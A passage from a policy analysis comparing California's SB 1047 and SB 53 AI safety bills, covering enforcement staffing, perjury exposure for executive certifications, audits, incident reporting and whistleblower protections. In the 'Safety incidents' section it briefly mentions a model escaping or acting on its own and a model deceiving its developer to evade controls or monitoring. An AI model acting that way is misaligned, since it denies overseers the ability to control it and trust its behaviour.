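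Both estimates come to $250,000 a year per position, including the consultants. SB 69 covered all kinds of AI, so its total is probably too high for a team that dealt only with the largest models. The SB 53 estimate covers work closer to what SB 1047 would have given the AG, but it may be too low for a team able to question a developer's tests.

The FMD would probably have cost considerably less than a full regulator because it would have had fewer powers. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) estimated that a seven-member California AI Safety Commission, proposed in a ballot initiative, would cost the state tens of millions of dollars a year, mostly covered by fees and penalties on AI companies. That commission could have certified companies' safety plans every year, delayed some expansions of their AI systems and fined them up to 20 percent of their California revenue. The FMD could have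 done none of these things.

Wiener was probably right that the state could afford the FMD. If five developers had split even a $7 million budget, each would have paid $1.4 million a year, while a single covered model cost more than $100 million to train. Irwin's question was harder to answer, because the leading AI companies would have been competing to hire the same people.

The estimates are evidence against Wiener's claim that the August amendments cost the state little. The enrolled bill sent the paperwork to the AG's office but dropped the fees that would have paid staff to review it. Penalties would have gone into an existing fund for public-rights enforcement, but only after the AG had won or settled a case.

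SB 69 passed two Assembly policy committees without a vote against it before reaching the Appropriations Committee in August 2025. The commission was still a proposed initiative in January 2026. Sen. Jerry McNerney has also pursued a milder version of the idea in SB 813, under which expert panels would write voluntary safety standards and a new state commission would approve the panels. His office's *CA Senate Approves McNerney's Bill to Establish Safety Standards for Artificial Intelligence* reports that the Senate passed SB 813 by 31–7 and sent it to the Assembly.

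### Who does the work under SB 53

SB 53 created no equivalent of the Frontier Model Division or its board. Wiener's July 2025 version would have given much of their work to the attorney general, including the power to redefine which large developers the law covered. By September he had divided that work among existing agencies, according to that month's analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

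The Office of Emergency Services receives and reviews reports of critical safety incidents. Large developers also send it confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. From 2027, the office must give the Legislature and the governor an annual, anonymised report on the incidents. This requirement restores part of a duty that Wiener had cut from SB 1047.

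The Department of Technology, where the FMD was first to be housed, must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. Only the Legislature can change the definitions. This largely meets the Chamber's 2024 objection to an agency that could change the threshold itself, but it makes the law slower to adapt.

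The AG brings the lawsuits and receives whistleblower reports, and from 2027 must publish an anonymised summary of those reports for lawmakers every year. The AG and the Office of Emergency Services may pass on the reports they receive. But SB 53 does not require any agency to advise the AG on whether a developer has broken the law. In a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, the AG's lawyers have to use whatever technical help they can find and pay for to work out what a company's safety framework required and whether the company did it.

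## Sworn certifications, audits and whistleblower reports

Under SB 1047, the attorney general would have had to learn of a skipped test before suing over it. Most information about compliance would have come from the developers, through declarations to the state, safety plans and incident reports. Auditors and employees would have provided a check on what the companies reported.

### What an executive had to swear

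Until August 2024, the bill required a developer's chief technology officer or someone more senior to certify to the Frontier Model Division, under penalty of perjury, that the company was complying.

The spring text also required a sworn certification from any developer that used the "limited duty exemption", which was for models expected to have no hazardous capabilities. The developer had to explain, before training, why its model qualified. *SB 1047 What You Need to Know With Anjney Midha*, an interview published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), warned that a developer could go to jail for misrepresenting a model's capabilities. The technology trade group Chamber of Progress complained in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* that developers would have to imagine every harmful use of every app built on their models or risk a perjury charge.

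In June, the Assembly privacy committee removed the exemption and with it the sworn forecast. The remaining certifications were due after release and then annually, so the executive would swear about a model the company had already trained and assessed, which is a much more reasonable requirement.

The certification still required judgment. It had to describe the "nature and magnitude" of the critical harms that the model might reasonably cause or enable, and assess the risk that following the safety protocol would not be enough to prevent them.

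### Could a bad prediction have meant jail?

In June the startup accelerator Y Combinator wrote a letter against the bill, and about 140 AI startups also signed the letter. It warned that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", according to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill*.

Wiener (2024) called this a scare tactic in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*. He wrote that perjury requires an intentional lie under oath, as on a tax return or a driver's license application, and added, "Incorrect predictions about a model's performance are not perjury."

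In its 2 August reply, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) conceded that Wiener was "generally correct" that perjury requires purposeful conduct, but argued that the legal standard was "willfulness", meaning that a person is willing to commit the act and knows the facts. The firm wrote that executives would have to decide which risks to include and could be charged for omitting "some dire consequence, regardless of likelihood".

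California law mostly supports Wiener. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 2640. Perjury (Pen. Code, § 118)* (2025), the state's standard jury instruction, a prosecutor must prove that:

- the defendant stated that something was true while knowing it was false;
- the false information was material;
- the defendant knew that the statement was under penalty of perjury and intended to declare falsely.

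A defendant who honestly but mistakenly believed a sworn statement is not guilty of perjury. The prosecutor also needs more than one witness's word that the statement was false. Andreessen Horowitz's definition of willfulness left out the most important requirement, knowledge that the statement is false. The certification covered only harms that a model might "reasonably" cause, so an executive did not have to list every remote possibility.

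Wiener's phrase "intentional lie" was slightly too narrow. Under section 125 of the California Penal Code, stating without qualification something one does not know to be true is equivalent to stating something one knows to be false. In *People v. Bass* (1959), a California appeals court applied this rule to a man who had testified that a doctor gave him a prescription for narcotics. He claimed he had been drunk and had relied on what the prescription said. Justice Fourt wrote that the man had at the very least spoken recklessly about something he did not know to be true, which "might well constitute perjury". But Fourt read section 125 together with the main perjury statute and distinguished the case from an honest mistake.

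An executive who swore, without checking, that the company had run every promised test could therefore have faced a perjury charge if it had not. Swearing that a risk seemed low would not have been perjury if the executive sincerely believed it, even if the opinion turned out to be wrong. Adding "in my opinion" would not have protected an executive who was lying about that belief. The court in *People v. Dixon* rejected that defense, relying on an earlier ruling that swearing to a belief one does not hold can be perjury.

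So Y Combinator's claim was wrong, and a16z's narrower version was weak. The investors had a better case that the clause would make people nervous, since an executive could reasonably worry about an investigation without expecting a conviction. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) notes that prosecutors rarely charge perjury and convict even more rarely, because intent is hard to prove, but also that some people feared an ambitious prosecutor might abuse the clause.

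Andreessen Horowitz also predicted that lawyers would tell developers to list so many risks that the certifications would become useless, as the firm said had happened with other disclosure rules. This is plausible, but the objection applies to any rule that asks for risk assessments, and the August amendments kept the assessments.

Wiener was less accurate about civil suits in his letter, where he repeated his mistaken June claim that the attorney general could sue only after a catastrophe.

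### What replaced the oath

In August Wiener replaced the certification with an unsworn "statement of compliance", sent to the Attorney General. The same senior executives had to sign it, and it still had to contain the risk assessments. The Legislature's enrolled text also required the signer to explain how they had verified compliance, including the materials they had reviewed and the outside parties they had relied on. The company had to submit the first statement within 30 days of releasing a model or using it internally for anything beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance.

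Wiener said in a press release that he was replacing criminal penalties for perjury with civil ones and that there were "now no criminal penalties in the bill". Calvin, however, wrote that the bill imposed no *new* criminal liability and that the statements would "conform with existing law on the submission of false documents to a public agency".

Calvin's account is the more accurate of the two. The enrolled bill contained no criminal penalties, as the press release said, but it also contained few civil penalties for lying. Its large penalties required harm or an imminent risk, and a false statement about a model that had hurt nobody would often involve neither. Another clause banned false or materially misleading statements about a safety protocol, but only if they also broke state competition law or some other state law. The bill set no specific penalty for violating that clause. The AG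 could have asked for an injunction or sued under the other state law.

The criminal exposure came from an existing law outside the bill. Calvin did not name the law, but California Penal Code *Section 115* (2024) is an obvious candidate. Under that section, knowingly offering a false "instrument" for filing in a public office is a felony, and no oath is required.

It is less certain whether a statement of compliance would have counted as an instrument. The Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 1945. Procuring Filing of False Document or Offering False Document* (2025) explains that courts interpret the word broadly but have been reluctant to include every filed paper. In a 2004 case about fishing records, a court asked whether the falsehood concerned a material fact. It also asked whether the law required or allowed the government to act on the information, or whether the document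 materially affected other people's rights. The court decided that the records qualified.

A statement of compliance probably would have too, since the law required it and the AG might have relied on it when deciding whether to investigate. A defense lawyer could have argued that the bill never told the AG to do anything with the statements. But an executive who knowingly lied in one would have taken a serious risk. The amendment changed very little for an honest executive who misjudged a model, because neither perjury nor section 115 covers honest mistakes.

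SB 53 does not require an annual statement of compliance. It bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and also bans large developers from making such statements about following their frameworks. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September 2025 analysis, a statement is exempt if it was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so an honest but unreasonable claim can break the law. In that respect SB 53 is stricter than the SB 1047 perjury clause that caused so much alarm, although the punishment is a fine rather than prison.

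### Published safety plans

The enrolled bill required developers to publish their safety protocols. They could redact only what was reasonably necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information, and they had to give the Attorney General the full version on request. They also had to publish an updated copy within 30 days of any material change.

Andreessen Horowitz had complained that competitors or bad actors could use public records requests to obtain confidential information from developers' reports. The enrolled bill exempted the protocols and audit reports sent to the Attorney General from the state's public records law.

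The bill also required developers to state their protocols' requirements objectively and in enough detail for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed them. Developers had to keep test records detailed enough for someone else to repeat the tests, but did not have to make those records public. These rules would have made it harder to hide a skipped test behind vague wording.

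SB 53 still requires large developers to publish their frameworks. It also requires every frontier developer that releases a new model to publish a "transparency report" covering basics such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They can redact these documents but must generally describe what they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

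SB 53 does not expressly give the Attorney General the right to see the full text on request. It also has no equivalent of the rule that a third party must be able to tell whether a company has complied, and that omission matters in disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex.

### Outside audits

The June plan would have required pre-release audit certificates from 2028. The enrolled bill replaced them with annual audits from 1 January 2026. Each audit report had to assess the developer's compliance and internal controls, and identify any violations the auditor found. The reports were subject to the same publication and redaction rules as safety protocols. Calvin said audits would help ensure that companies did not redact too much.

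Audits were probably the bill's best way of finding a skipped test without an insider's help, because auditors could see unredacted material and compare a developer's records with its promises. But the developer would hire the auditor, who might want to be hired again the next year. Andreessen Horowitz also argued that without standard benchmarks for AI safety, neither auditors nor companies would know exactly what a good audit should measure. The state was going to write binding rules for auditors, but it apparently had until January 2027, a year after the audits were due to begin.

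The enrolled bill let the AG seek fines from auditors who lied, even if nobody had been hurt, but the drafting was sloppy. The penalty clause specifically cited the paragraph about publishing audit reports, although the ban on lying was in the next paragraph. A dishonest auditor could probably still have been fined, because the clause also covered intentional or reckless violations of the other audit rules. The maximum fine for an auditor's first offense was less clear, because the $50,000 limit for a first violation referred only to the section on computing clusters and the bill gave no separate figure for auditors. Later violations carried fines of up to $100,000, with a total limit of $10 million for related violations.

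SB 53 has no audit requirement. In July 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed annual audits starting in 2030, to give the "nascent industry" of AI auditors time to grow. By September, Wiener had dropped the audits, among other changes to address opponents' concerns. If the committee was right about how long the industry needed, SB 1047's 2026 start date for audits was very optimistic.

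### Safety incidents

SB 1047 gave developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, starting when they learned of it or had good reason to believe it had happened. The August amendments kept this deadline. An incident had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of a critical harm. It could involve a model acting on its own without a user's request, the theft or escape of its weights, a critical failure of its safety controls, or someone's unauthorized use of it to cause a critical harm.

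Most of the incidents on this list can happen before anyone is hurt, so the AG could have learned of an imminent risk in time to ask a court to intervene. But this depended on the developer noticing the incident and deciding that it had increased the risk enough to report.

SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report most incidents to the Office of Emergency Services. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Members of the public can also report incidents.

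The definition of an incident changed even more than the deadline. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours if someone stole a dangerous model's weights and the theft demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if the thief had not yet used them. The July 2025 version of SB 53 also covered such thefts, but the final version covers them only if they result in death or injury. The main incident that the final version covers without actual harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behavior, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

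### Employees who speak up

A developer could have left a skipped test out of its reports, but hiding the omission from the people who were supposed to run the test would have been harder. The June text barred developers from preventing employees from reporting violations to the Attorney General, or punishing them for doing so. Wiener promised the privacy committee that he would expand this protection. The committee's analysis opened with a letter in which AI company employees wrote that their employers had "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight".

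The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) explained that existing law mainly protected people who reported violations of state law. The expanded bill also let employees report dangerous models to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner. Under the enrolled text, an employee needed reasonable cause to believe that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The employer did not have to be breaking any law, and the model did not have to be large enough for the rest of the bill to apply, which made the provision useful for dangers that legislators had failed to anticipate.

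The enrolled bill protected ordinary employees as well as contractors, corporate officers and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks. Developers had to run an anonymous internal reporting process, send monthly updates to the person who complained, and share complaints at least quarterly with directors and officers who were not implicated. In August Wiener let contractors' staff use the developer's process, so contractors no longer had to set up their own. He also let the Attorney General and the Labor Commissioner publish redacted complaints.

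SB 53 keeps the anonymous process for large developers, including the monthly updates, but protects fewer people. Its special protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The July 2025 version included contractors, but Wiener later removed them. Protected employees can report a violation of the law's disclosure rules, or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, to the AG, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. An engineer outside the safety team who learns of a skipped test must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected legal violations but helps less when a model is dangerous but the company has broken no rule.
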